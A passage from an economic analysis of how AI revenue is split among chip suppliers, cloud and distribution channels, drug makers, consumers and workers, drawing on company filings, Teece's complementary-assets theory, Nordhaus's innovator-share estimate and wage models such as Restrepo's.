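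Competition among models is stronger still. The OECD counted about ten companies offering the best combinations of quality and price, with another 15 less than a year behind. New models replaced about 30% of the leading ones each month. The quality-adjusted price of text models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A shortage of chips therefore shifts income from a layer where about ten companies compete to layers dominated by one or three.

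Computing contracts are also concentrated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by the little-known tracking site AIStockWire, assigns $848 billion of signed contracts to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. That is more than half of the total, though the tally counts some contracts at their maximum value.

Ownership of power plants and data-centre buildings is more dispersed, but Tunguz estimates that their owners together keep only 8% of the gross profit. The prices they charge have also risen less. Asking rents for small blocks of data-centre space in the main North American markets rose about 4% between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while CoreWeave's new contracts cost more than twice its current average. A site that already has power and chips can command a high price, but so far most of the increase seems to go to the companies that rent out the chips.

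The best reply is that suppliers at several layers can each withhold something a developer needs. A developer can't run its model without chips, and Nvidia can't deliver them without TSMC's factories, the machines in those factories, and memory. If each of these has only one or two suppliers, each supplier can demand a share of the gains, like the sole electricity supplier in the earlier bargaining example. So physical limits can leave five or ten winners, a less concentrated outcome than a software-only takeoff in which one developer wins everything.

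Anthropic's contracts provide some support for this. It has at least seven large suppliers, and newcomers can gain quickly if they have spare chips. One customer paid SpaceX $5.0 billion in the third quarter, over a third of SpaceX's revenue. Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX also develops AI models, so Anthropic may well be financing a competitor.

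Defenders of the claim also point out that millions of people own part of Nvidia, Microsoft or Amazon through pensions and index funds. Until November 2026, few people outside Anthropic and its investors could own any of it, so income that moved from Anthropic to its suppliers reached more people. But shareholdings are very unequal, and most people in the world own no shares. Anthropic's listing has also weakened the argument, because the same pension funds can now buy its shares.

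Physical limits probably spread income among more companies than a runaway software lead would. But compared with today's competition among developers, a chip shortage moves income towards a few companies that face fewer rivals. The gains would spread widely only if the scarce input had many competing owners, as electricity does in some places, or if a broad public owned the companies that control it.

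### How long the rents could last

CoreWeave's prices suggest that its customers expect the shortage to ease. If a customer can pay $40 million per megawatt for one year or $22.5 million a year for five, the five-year contract costs $112.5 million per megawatt. Valuing the first year at $40 million leaves about $18 million for each of the other four. Customers therefore seem to expect prices to fall by more than half, though prices would still be twice CoreWeave's current average. Part of the discount may instead come from sellers accepting less in return for guaranteed income, which helps them borrow.

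A lot of new supply is coming. The OECD report puts capital spending by the five largest American technology companies at $400 billion in 2025 and an expected $660 billion in 2026. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors considers SpaceX's contract the obvious one to end first, because it would bring SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and either side can give notice from early 2027. Power suppliers' income is smaller but should last longer, because some of Anthropic's power terms run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases.

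Custom chips could reduce Nvidia's share. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as on Nvidia's GPUs, so it can shift some work if one supplier charges too much. But Nvidia's gross margin was still rising in early 2026. The main alternatives come from Google and Amazon, which already own much of the cloud layer, so a developer that switched to their chips would strengthen their position while weakening Nvidia's. Anthropic is also beginning to take on part of the infrastructure owners' role. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to equip some data centres that other companies operate.

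The market falls of November 2026 make the outlook less certain. American share indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic's shares began trading, yet the shares closed 17% above their offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). One day's trading is weak evidence about who will earn the profits from AI. Bond yields are a clearer warning about the neoclouds. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15%, and Nvidia said it would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting such companies. Lambda had missed a lease deadline, which allowed Anthropic to end a $34.9 billion contract, and up to $44.6 billion of computing from Nscale depended on financing that Nscale had not yet found.

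If lenders withdraw while demand for AI stays high, companies will build fewer data centres and the owners of existing chips can charge high prices for longer. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would gain most, because they can pay for much of their construction with income from their other businesses. If demand falls as well, chips will stand idle and their owners will lose the rents, except where take-or-pay contracts protect them. Anthropic is exposed in both cases, because it would have to keep renting at short notice if its suppliers couldn't build, and would still owe its minimum payments if its customers left.

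## What firms that control access to customers collect

EMI, a British electronics and record company, invented the CAT scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost the lead there to two rivals, Technicare and General Electric. The scanner was complicated, and EMI was slow to realise how much training and servicing hospitals needed. Its rivals already provided both for other medical equipment, and once the scanner was on the market they could take it apart and copy its main features. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year that the scanner business collapsed and another company had to rescue EMI.

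In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, the economist David Teece uses this case to explain how an inventor can lose the profit from a successful invention. AI developers could face the same problem if other firms control access to their customers.

### Teece's conditions

To earn money from an invention, a company usually also needs what Teece calls complementary assets, such as distribution, servicing or a factory. Some are generic, meaning many suppliers can provide them. Almost any shoe factory can make a new running shoe, for instance. Others are specialised, meaning the invention depends on that particular asset or the asset depends on the invention. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, and those shops were of little use without the engine.

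How much the inventor keeps depends on who owns these assets and on how easily rivals can copy the invention. Slightly simplified, the predictions are:

| | Many firms can supply what the inventor needs | A few firms own what the inventor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy | The inventor keeps most of the profit and can hire the rest by contract | The inventor has time to build or buy its own assets, but may have to share until then |
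| Easy to copy | Imitators compete, and customers get much of the gain | The asset owners get most of the profit, and conceivably all of it |

Complementary assets such as distribution are not very important while an industry is still trying out different designs. Once it settles on one, firms compete more on price, and their survival can depend on access to distribution.

AI models mostly belong in the bottom row, since rivals are usually only months behind. Developers do have one protection, similar to one Teece describes in petrochemicals. Companies that license a chemical process often keep the catalyst secret and can stop supplying it to a plant that breaks the contract. Similarly, a developer that runs its model on servers it controls can keep the weights secret, although distillation makes this less effective. The industry also seems to have settled on a design, since most language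 models are based on the Transformer and customers can switch between them with limited technical work. Under Teece's theory, channels should therefore be gaining influence about now.

A software-only takeoff could reverse this. If efficiency doubled every two weeks, a model with a three-month lead would be very hard to copy, and the leader would move to the top row. The leader would still need some of the same channels, but their owners would no longer have an equally good model to sell instead.

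### Cloud marketplaces

Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to the prospectus passage that Rijo quotes, Anthropic contracts directly with customers even when they buy through a cloud platform, and pays the cloud company a fee. This route often suits large companies because they already have an account and a security review in place, and may have promised the cloud company a minimum yearly spend that Claude can count towards.

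In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue, about $2.16 billion, came through Amazon and Google, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' findings from the confidential draft prospectus. The share was 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. Reuters estimated that the two companies kept about $351 million of those 2025 sales, or 16 cents per dollar.

How these sales appear in a developer's accounts depends on whether it reports gross or net revenue. Suppose a hospital buys $100 of Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $16. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the public prospectus uses the gross method, so Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. Under the net method, it would record $84 of revenue and no expense for Amazon's share. Its profit is the same either way.

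OpenAI counts only its own cut of sales through Microsoft, about 20 cents per dollar, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). OpenAI treats Microsoft as the provider in these sales, so Microsoft probably pays to run the models. Anthropic pays for its own computing, and the marketplace fee comes on top. Microsoft's share is about five times Amazon's, but because of this difference in costs, that doesn't mean Microsoft drives a bargain five times as hard.

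OpenAI has told investors and employees that the gross method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The difference was only about $351 million in 2025, but it has grown quickly. Haranas (2026) reports in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* that Anthropic's fees to channel partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Anthropic's total spending on sales, marketing and partnerships was $120 million in the earlier period, so its fees in the first half of 2026 were between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. That was about 17% of its $16.3 billion in revenue for the half-year, up from less than 8% in 2025.

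What partners kept of each dollar they sold depends on how many of the sales went through them:

| Share of Anthropic's revenue sold through partners | Average fee per dollar of those sales |
|---|---|
| 47%, as in 2025 | 35 cents |
| 60% | 28 cents |
| 80% | 21 cents |
| 100% | 17 cents |

Even if partners had handled every sale, the average fee would have been slightly higher than the 16 cents Reuters estimated for 2025. Perhaps the cloud companies raised their rates, or Microsoft's terms were more expensive. Any fees paid to consulting firms that help customers install Claude probably explain little of the difference, because the cloud companies seem to have received nearly all of the channel fees in 2025.

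Anthropic paid more in these fees than it spent on the computing needed to serve customers, which Kahn reports cost $2.4 billion in the same six months. Some of the fees pay for work such as billing and sales, and the filing doesn't show how much is rent.

Teece also warns that a distribution partner may learn enough to become a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have their own models. Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate computing power and which models they promote. Amazon and Google were also collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025.

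Anthropic's best protection is probably that three competing cloud companies sell Claude. If one demanded half of every sale, Anthropic could sell directly or steer customers to the other two. A developer whose model was available from only one cloud company would be in a weaker position.

### Phones, browsers and messaging apps

Most people use whatever search engine or assistant their phone offers first. Evidence in the American antitrust case over Google's search engine showed that Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default on phones and browsers, and that it gave Apple 36% of the advertising revenue from searches in Apple's Safari browser. Apple's share was more than twice the percentage that cloud companies kept from sales of Claude in 2025.

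In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser and its Gemini AI app. He allowed Google to keep paying for default placement, and in December he limited default contracts to one year. Google and the Justice Department appealed in early 2026.

The limit lets AI developers bid for placement every year, but much of the benefit may go to the companies selling it. Suppose the default position on a phone is worth $10 billion a year to Google and $4 billion to its best rival. Google can win with a bid just above $4 billion. If an AI developer that values the position at $8 billion joins the bidding, Google has to pay just above $8 billion to win. The phone maker's income from the position doubles, and the developer gains nothing.

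Payment can also go the other way. Apple uses Gemini for its Siri assistant and reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for it. Google earns advertising revenue when people search on an iPhone, but it gets no ad revenue or customers from answers that Siri gives under Apple's name. Apple also had several developers to choose from. So Google pays Apple for access to iPhone users when it can earn money from them, and otherwise sells Apple a component at a price that competition keeps down.

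Owners of popular apps can shut rivals out altogether. In October 2025, Meta announced new terms for WhatsApp that would exclude general-purpose AI chatbots from January 2026, leaving only its own, Meta AI. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms while an investigation continued. The European Commission opened its own case the same month, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to impose a similar order. In March, Meta said it would let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year in return for a fee.

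The fee matters as much as the right of access. A chatbot that earns an average of two cents per message can't pay three cents to deliver each one. If regulators only require WhatsApp to admit rival chatbots, Meta could still take most of what those rivals earn, or charge a fee that none of them can afford.

### Shops and business software

Amazon is trying to keep agents that shop for their users off its site. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon argued that the agent entered the site without permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that customers may choose software to act for them. In March 2026 a federal judge barred the agent from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued, but an appeals court soon suspended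 the order.

Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay to appear near the top of its search results. It could lose a lot of that revenue if shoppers start with an AI agent instead of Amazon's own page, because an agent comparing kettles won't necessarily pick the one with the best ad placement. The agent's developer would then control access to those shoppers, and sellers may eventually pay the developer for recommendations.

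Business software firms control their customers' records, which agents also need. A model that drafts replies to complaints is more useful if it can read earlier messages, orders and refunds. In May 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace messaging service, to stop other companies from copying customers' messages in bulk for AI search tools. Salesforce also sells AI products that use those messages.

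A customer usually owns the records in its software but may find them hard to move. The software firm can therefore charge an AI developer for access, up to roughly what it would cost the customer to switch. If switching would cost the customer $2 million, and a model with access to its records would save it $5 million, the software firm might take up to $2 million of the saving before the customer would leave. AI could lower that limit, since coding agents are good at moving data and rewriting connections between programs.

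### Licences, trials and physical plant

Teece notes that a rival can rarely gain exclusive control of an essential asset without the government's cooperation. In medicine and law, governments restrict who may do the work. A developer may have an excellent diagnostic model, but a doctor still has to take responsibility for the treatment. There are too many doctors for any one of them to demand much from a developer, but licensing limits their number, so as a group they can charge more than they could in an open market. In most American states only lawyers may own law firms, so a developer can sell software to a firm but can't buy the firm and keep its profit.

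Like England's public hospitals, some firms that control access to customers can't earn much from that control. A regulated power company may be the only firm allowed to run a region's grid, and so the only possible buyer of a model that runs it better. If the model saved $100 million of fuel a year, regulators would often require the company to pass the savings on to households, so it would have little reason to pay the developer much.

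Drug discovery shows the division of payment more clearly, because companies announce the terms of their deals. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, designs drug molecules with AI. In January 2024 it announced agreements with two large drug makers:

| Payment to Isomorphic | Eli Lilly | Novartis |
|---|---|---|
| At signing | $45 million | $37.5 million |
| If the work reaches agreed milestones, at most | $1.7 billion | $1.2 billion |

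Eli Lilly also agreed to pay royalties that rise with sales, up to a low double-digit percentage.

Only about 3% of the maximum payment in either deal was guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on later success, and about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If Lilly eventually owed a tenth of the milestone payments, Isomorphic would receive $170 million on top of the initial $45 million.

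Royalties could be worth more. If a drug sold $2 billion a year and the royalty averaged 10%, Isomorphic would get $200 million a year and Lilly would keep $1.8 billion. But Lilly would have to make and sell the drug, and would already have paid for its trials and for trials of other drugs that failed. Much of its share would therefore compensate it for cost and risk. Some is probably also rent, because few companies can run large trials in many countries and then sell the drug in all of them.

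Better AI could raise or lower the developer's share, depending on what it improves. If many developers can produce promising molecules cheaply, places in trials become the bottleneck and drug makers can pay less for each molecule. A model that predicts which molecules will work is more valuable to its developer. Suppose a trial programme costs $300 million and an approved drug is worth $5 billion. With a 10% chance of approval, a molecule is worth $200 million on average after trial costs. With a 30% chance, it is worth $1.2 billion. If only one developer could offer the better odds, it could demand a large part of the extra $1 billion. If its rivals caught up, most of that money would go to the drug makers instead, at least until competition among them reduced their gains.

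### Whether progress itself depends on customers

Channels to customers are a way to earn money from a finished model. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that developers also need them to make better models. He expects AI to automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce superintelligence in other fields.

Reed starts from the claim that a model gets good at what it can practise. Programmers have left an enormous record of their work online, but for most other jobs the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Training on those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help much if there are no relevant examples. Reed thinks simulations wouldn't fill the gap, because researchers can't tell whether a simulated negotiation is realistic without checking it against real ones. Even in programming,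 he notes, maintainers of real projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Some information also doesn't exist until customers choose what to buy.

Reed concludes that the organisations holding this data have much more power than they realise. If Reed is right, a developer could not leave hospitals, manufacturers and other businesses behind in a software-only takeoff. Reed's argument implies that a developer would have to deploy its models widely before they could do most of the valuable work, which is a stronger claim than Cunningham and colleagues' point that broad abilities may lag behind narrow ones.

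The general idea is plausible because developers already learn from how people use their products, but Reed calls his claim about missing data partly a guess. The most obvious objection is that AI researchers could invent a model that learns on the job as quickly as a person does. Such a model might need only a few weeks of contact with customers in each occupation. Reed answers that nobody could tell whether the learning method worked without trying it on real problems. That seems right, although a developer might need only a fairly small range of problems to find a method that works on many others.

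Even if Reed is right about progress, data holders may not collect much. A developer that wants chest X-rays can approach any of the dozens of English hospital trusts that use AI to read them, so one trust's refusal hardly matters. Data is also easy to copy. Once a few hospitals have sold theirs, the rest have less to offer, so each has a reason to sell first. Hospitals could get more by negotiating together or by selling access for a limited time. A company with the only good records of some industrial process is in a stronger position.

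Customers also give away some of this bargaining power when they use AI. A business that lets a developer learn from its corrections may be training a product that its competitors can buy next year. It could ask for a lower price in return, but each customer's contribution is usually too small to earn much of a discount.

### Selling without the channel

A developer can avoid some channels by letting its agents use existing software through the screen, as an employee would, so the software firm doesn't need to build a connection for them. Reed describes this as one of two ways to open up more work to AI, along with turning more of the world into data that a model can read directly.

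This would threaten business software firms that charge for each user. Suppose a company pays $1,000 a year for each of 100 employees to use an accounting program. If agents do the work and the company needs only ten accounts, the software firm's income from that customer falls from $100,000 to $10,000. The firm will probably change how it charges before that happens, for example by billing for each invoice the program handles. It could also forbid agents in its contracts. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity therefore matters beyond shopping, because a legal right to shut out agents would protect firms that have no technical way to block them.

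Developers can also sell directly. By late October 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 business customers who each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025, according to Tully. It has been offering them lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with minimum payments, Kahn reports. Annual revenue figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) imply that direct sales rose from about $260 million in 2024 to $2.4 billion in 2025, if direct sales include everything that Amazon and Google did not handle. But sales through those two companies grew almost twice as fast, so Anthropic has so far become more dependent on them as it has grown.

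A model developer's third option is to compete with the firms that sell its model. Anthropic supplies Claude to other companies' coding tools and also sells its own, Claude Code. By February 2026, Claude Code had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion, according to Patience, or about 18% of Anthropic's total at the time. Developers can also cut off a channel. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company.

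Reed suspects that developers may do best by taking over whole industries one at a time, because they would then get both the profit and the data. Teece's theory also favours owning the specialised assets an invention depends on when the invention is easy to copy, though he adds that innovators often lack the money or time to acquire them. The leading AI developers have far more money than EMI did, but time may still be a problem. Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025, partly to develop its own drugs, which will need the same years of trials as any other company's.

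An AI developer could build a coding tool in months, but not a hospital network or a record of successful drug trials. Coding-tool makers therefore have little protection unless their customers are unusually loyal. If a software-only takeoff lasted a year, most drugs that entered trials at its start would still be in trials at its end, and the developer would still need the companies running them. A slower, physically constrained takeoff would give those companies more time to charge for access, but it would also give developers time to buy them or build replacements.

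## What reaches customers and workers

Inventors have usually kept very little of what their inventions are worth. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all of the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

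His method starts from the gap between price and cost. When an innovation makes a product cheaper to produce, its price at first falls by less than its cost, and the innovator keeps the difference as extra profit. Rivals then copy the innovation and the gap closes. From profits and productivity growth in American non-farm business, Nordhaus estimated that innovators start with about 7% of the saving and lose about a fifth of their remaining share each year. If the saving itself lasts indefinitely, the innovator's share of its total value is

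initial share × r ÷ (r + yearly loss)

where r is the rate at which people discount future benefits. A rate of 9% roughly reproduces the 2.2%. The table keeps that rate and changes the other two numbers:

| Innovator's initial share | Yearly loss | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 5% | 32% |

If a takeoff left one developer without close rivals, that developer might start with half of the saving and lose its share slowly, which would give it about a third of the total.

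Very fast progress could also raise the innovator's share, even if rivals always catch up after three months. An algorithm that stays useful for twenty years produces most of its value after rivals have copied it, but if a better one replaces it after two months, its inventor has it alone for its whole useful life.

Nordhaus's estimate covers innovators' profits in an economy where firms could usually get more of the other inputs they needed. If chips or power are scarce, the owners of those inputs can take part of what would otherwise reach customers. Even at 2.2%, innovators would keep $220 billion a year if AI added $10 trillion of value annually.

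### Falling prices

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. Epoch AI measured the lowest price customers could pay for a model that reached certain scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Prices for other scores fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, though the fastest falls were recent and may not last.

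Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. After OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model in July 2026, customers could get the capability of its March flagship for about one-thirteenth of the price per token, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026). OpenAI did not change the price of its best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and charged twice as much for a faster version of it.

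Prices across the whole market have fallen more slowly. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, which means prices halved about once a year. One likely reason is that Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching an old standard. A customer who is satisfied with that standard gains much more than one who always buys the newest model.

A customer's bill can rise even as the price per token falls. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that AI agents use far more tokens for each task, so using AI could become more expensive overall. If an agent needs 100 times as many tokens as a chatbot and each token costs a thirteenth as much, the bill is nearly eight times as high. The customer still gains if the agent's work is worth more than the bill. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that high running costs for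 new, difficult tasks are unlikely to persist, because the price of any given level of capability falls so quickly.

### What people would accept to give up chatbots

Many people use chatbots without paying, so company revenue is a poor measure of what chatbots are worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person saw one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve. The area under the curve is the average value of a month's access, and the median is the amount that half of users would refuse.

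| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned an estimated $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. The value American users got beyond what they paid was about twelve times that. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by two of the researchers, which put the surplus in 2024 at $97 billion and the four companies' American revenue at about $7 billion. Both comparisons fit Nordhaus's pattern, although they use revenue rather than profit.

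The typical user would give up every chatbot for a month for the price of a cheap lunch, but a small group of users accounts for much of the surplus. About 12% refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them at $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average.

Growth in the surplus has also slowed. Nguyen's online update, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

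These answers are hypothetical, since nobody lost access or received money. People also tend to ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so the average user probably wouldn't pay $124.50 a month for a subscription. The $500 cap, however, lowers the estimate. The comparison with revenue is also uneven, because almost half of the users surveyed in March used AI for work, but the $14.2 billion excludes what businesses pay.

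The question covered all AI tools together, which helps explain why developers collect so little. A user who values chatbots at $100 a month may not care which one she has, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Competing developers can charge her only for what their own model does better, while a sole developer could charge her for the whole $100. It would probably lose more than half its users if it charged everyone $20, but it could offer a weak free version and a very expensive good one. The surplus is large partly because developers compete, so it could shrink if a takeoff left only one.

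The surveys also count people only as users. Someone who lost a job to AI and now uses a chatbot to write job applications adds to the surplus, but the calculation leaves out their lost wages.

### Businesses that use AI

Most businesses have so far gained little from AI that they can measure. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee in the past three years. On average, executives reported a gain of 0.29% and expected a further 1.4% over the next three years.

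The executives answered before most of 2026's stronger models came out, so these numbers may already be too low. But Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a later survey of 734 executives, published in May. They found that most firms use AI in a shallow way, mainly by buying subscriptions, and that productivity gains have outpaced revenue. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, an earlier version of the paper, found the largest gains in finance and high-skill services.

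Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue is probably just late. Customers may instead be getting the gain. If AI lets each accountant prepare 25% more tax returns, and competition cuts the price of a return by 20%, sales per employee don't change. Clients are better off, but the firm's accounts don't show it.

Suppose every accounting firm spends $100 to prepare a return and charges $110. The first firm to use AI cuts its cost to $80 and can keep charging $110, so its profit per return triples to $30. Once its rivals have the same software, they undercut one another until the price falls to about $90. Each firm again makes $10 per return, and each client saves $20. A firm without AI would lose $10 on every return, so firms have to buy it even if none of them expects it to raise their profits for long.

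A firm can keep more of the gain if it has few rivals, or if they can't copy how it uses AI, perhaps because it has unusual data. AI could leave fewer firms in this position by making it cheaper to start a competitor. Digital Watch's *OECD paper examines competition effects of AI adoption in downstream markets* summarises an OECD paper that raises this possibility. But AI could also weaken competition. *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets* (Thiemann, 2025) lists algorithmic collusion as a concern, where firms' pricing software keeps prices high without an explicit agreement.

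A shortage of chips would delay the benefit to customers. If only some accounting firms can get enough computing power, the others can't undercut them, and the firms that have it keep the extra profit until more capacity arrives. Their cloud suppliers would want a share of that profit when contracts came up for renewal. If software alone drove rapid progress and several developers ended up with similar models, most firms could get good AI cheaply, and prices to customers would probably fall sooner.

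### Pay for work that AI can do

Customers are mostly also workers, and cheap tax returns are little comfort to an accountant who has lost most of her income. In Restrepo's model, where computing power can do any kind of work, no employer would pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job, so

highest hourly wage = price of a unit of compute × units needed for an hour's work

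People who can do several kinds of work end up in the one that takes the most compute to replace.

Anthropic recently paid up to $13 an hour to rent a chip at short notice. If one such chip could do a translator's job, employers wouldn't pay translators more than about $13 an hour. If better software let the chip do the work of ten translators, that limit on pay would drop to about $1.30. A shortage that doubled the price of chips would double the limit. Expensive computing power is bad for AI's customers but protects the pay of workers AI could replace.

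In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a fixed level in the long run. Wages then stop growing, while output keeps growing with the stock of chips. If computers could do nine times as much work as all people together, wages would make up at most a tenth of income, and at 99 times, at most a hundredth. Some jobs that aren't essential to growth, such as live performance or hospitality, might stay with people permanently, but they would pay less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace those workers.

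Restrepo also proves that total wages would not fall below their level before AI if people and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If wages did fall below that level, a group of workers could earn more by setting up a separate economy without AI and producing as they did before. This result applies to workers as a whole, so some individuals could still earn less. The separate economy would also need land and electricity, and data centres might outbid it for both, so the guarantee is weakest in a physically constrained takeoff.

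How wages reach their limit depends on what is holding AI back. Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour. If AI can already do her work but chips are scarce, firms automate it only once computing becomes cheap enough, and her pay changes gradually. Restrepo finds that total wages rise steadily in this case, although pay in some occupations can fall for a while. If chips are plentiful and only the algorithm is missing, her pay may drop from $40 to $6 within a day of someone finding it. Meanwhile, workers whose jobs AI can't yet do can be paid unusually well.

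A software-only takeoff looks like the second case, but not exactly, because Restrepo assumes plentiful chips and a software-only takeoff has a nearly fixed number of them. A new algorithm would cause a sudden drop in pay only if it ran efficiently enough for the existing chips to take over most of the work. Programmers might be affected first, since Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer.

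### Pay for physical work

Restrepo's result depends on AI being able to control machines that do physical work too. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops that assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often much harder for computers than mathematics. Bara supposes that at least one essential physical task can never be automated. Output is then

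Y = A × (cognitive work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

where A is productivity, and workers' share of income stays at β forever instead of shrinking to zero.

If β is 0.5 and AI raises the amount of cognitive work 100-fold, output rises tenfold, and so does the pay of each physical worker, such as an electrician or a nurse. But people who had lost office jobs would want physical ones. If the number of physical workers doubled, their pay would rise about sevenfold instead. Training and licences would limit how quickly people could switch.

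The share is constant because the formula's elasticity of substitution is 1. With a lower elasticity, physical workers' share would rise towards 100% as cognitive work became abundant, and with a higher one it would fall towards zero.

The assumption that computers will never be able to do physical work is also a strong one. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and computing power grows about 22% a year. Computers can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. If computing power doubled every year, the same calculation would give about 3 years and 27 years. These figures are very rough, and a robot needs motors and materials as well as compute. But the figures suggest that physical workers could do well for decades and still end up in the same position as everyone else.

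In a software-only takeoff, robots would remain scarce because someone has to build them, while office work could become very cheap within a year or two. Physical workers would gain relative to office workers, as long as customers could still afford their work. In a physically constrained takeoff, office workers' pay would fall more slowly, and building power plants and data centres would increase demand for electricians, welders and builders. Those workers could earn high pay during the boom, but their pay could fall sharply afterwards because some of the new factories would make robots.

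AI's effects on building work look small so far. British construction executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had raised employment at their firms by about 0.1% over three years, while those in hotels, restaurants and transport reported a fall of about 0.4%. Construction firms also expected much smaller productivity gains than information and communications firms did. These results cover a whole industry, so they could easily miss a shortage of electricians where many data centres are being built. The survey also didn't cover AI's effect on pay.

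### Young workers and new jobs

The clearest signs of job losses are among young people in office jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied American payroll records and found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly where AI replaces people's work rather than helping with it. The research firm Revelio Labs applied the same method to online job profiles, and by August 2026 it put the relative decline at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages (Esposito and Zhang, 2026, *AI and the Two Margins of Work*).

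More than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey said AI had not changed employment at their firms. Both findings can be true, because a firm that wants fewer staff can stop hiring. British firms that expected AI to reduce employment thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which mostly hurts those looking for a first job. However, Esposito and Zhang cite research on Danish records that found no change in pay or hours two years after adoption and ruled out effects larger than 2%. That research covers weaker models than those now in use.

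Esposito and Zhang explain in a model why job losses might appear before new jobs. A firm uses AI for a task when the computing power and the human checking cost less than having a person do it. It can save that labour immediately, but it needs time to find enough customers to expand. New products take even longer, because founders have to develop and test them before hiring many people. The model's AI improvement makes computing 50% more efficient and starting a project easier:

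| How the efficiency gain arrives | Largest fall in paid hours | Time until hours recover | Paid hours after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.6% | 3 years | 0.3% higher |
| Spread over seven years | 0.2% | 7 years | 0.3% higher |

Real wages also fall by about 9% at first if the gain arrives all at once, compared with 0.1% at their lowest if it is gradual. Workers end up about equally well off either way, but the larger initial fall is a reason for them to fear a software-only takeoff more than a slower, physically constrained one. However, the modelled improvement is tiny compared with a takeoff, and wages might not recover if AI could also do the new jobs. The model also treats everyone as a single household that owns all the firms and computing power, so it can't show what happens to workers who own neither.

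Paid hours recover partly because people spend more as they get richer, but richer people may also choose to work less. If that preference is stronger than Esposito and Zhang assume, paid hours are still about 0.5% below their starting level after 15 years, even though people consume more.

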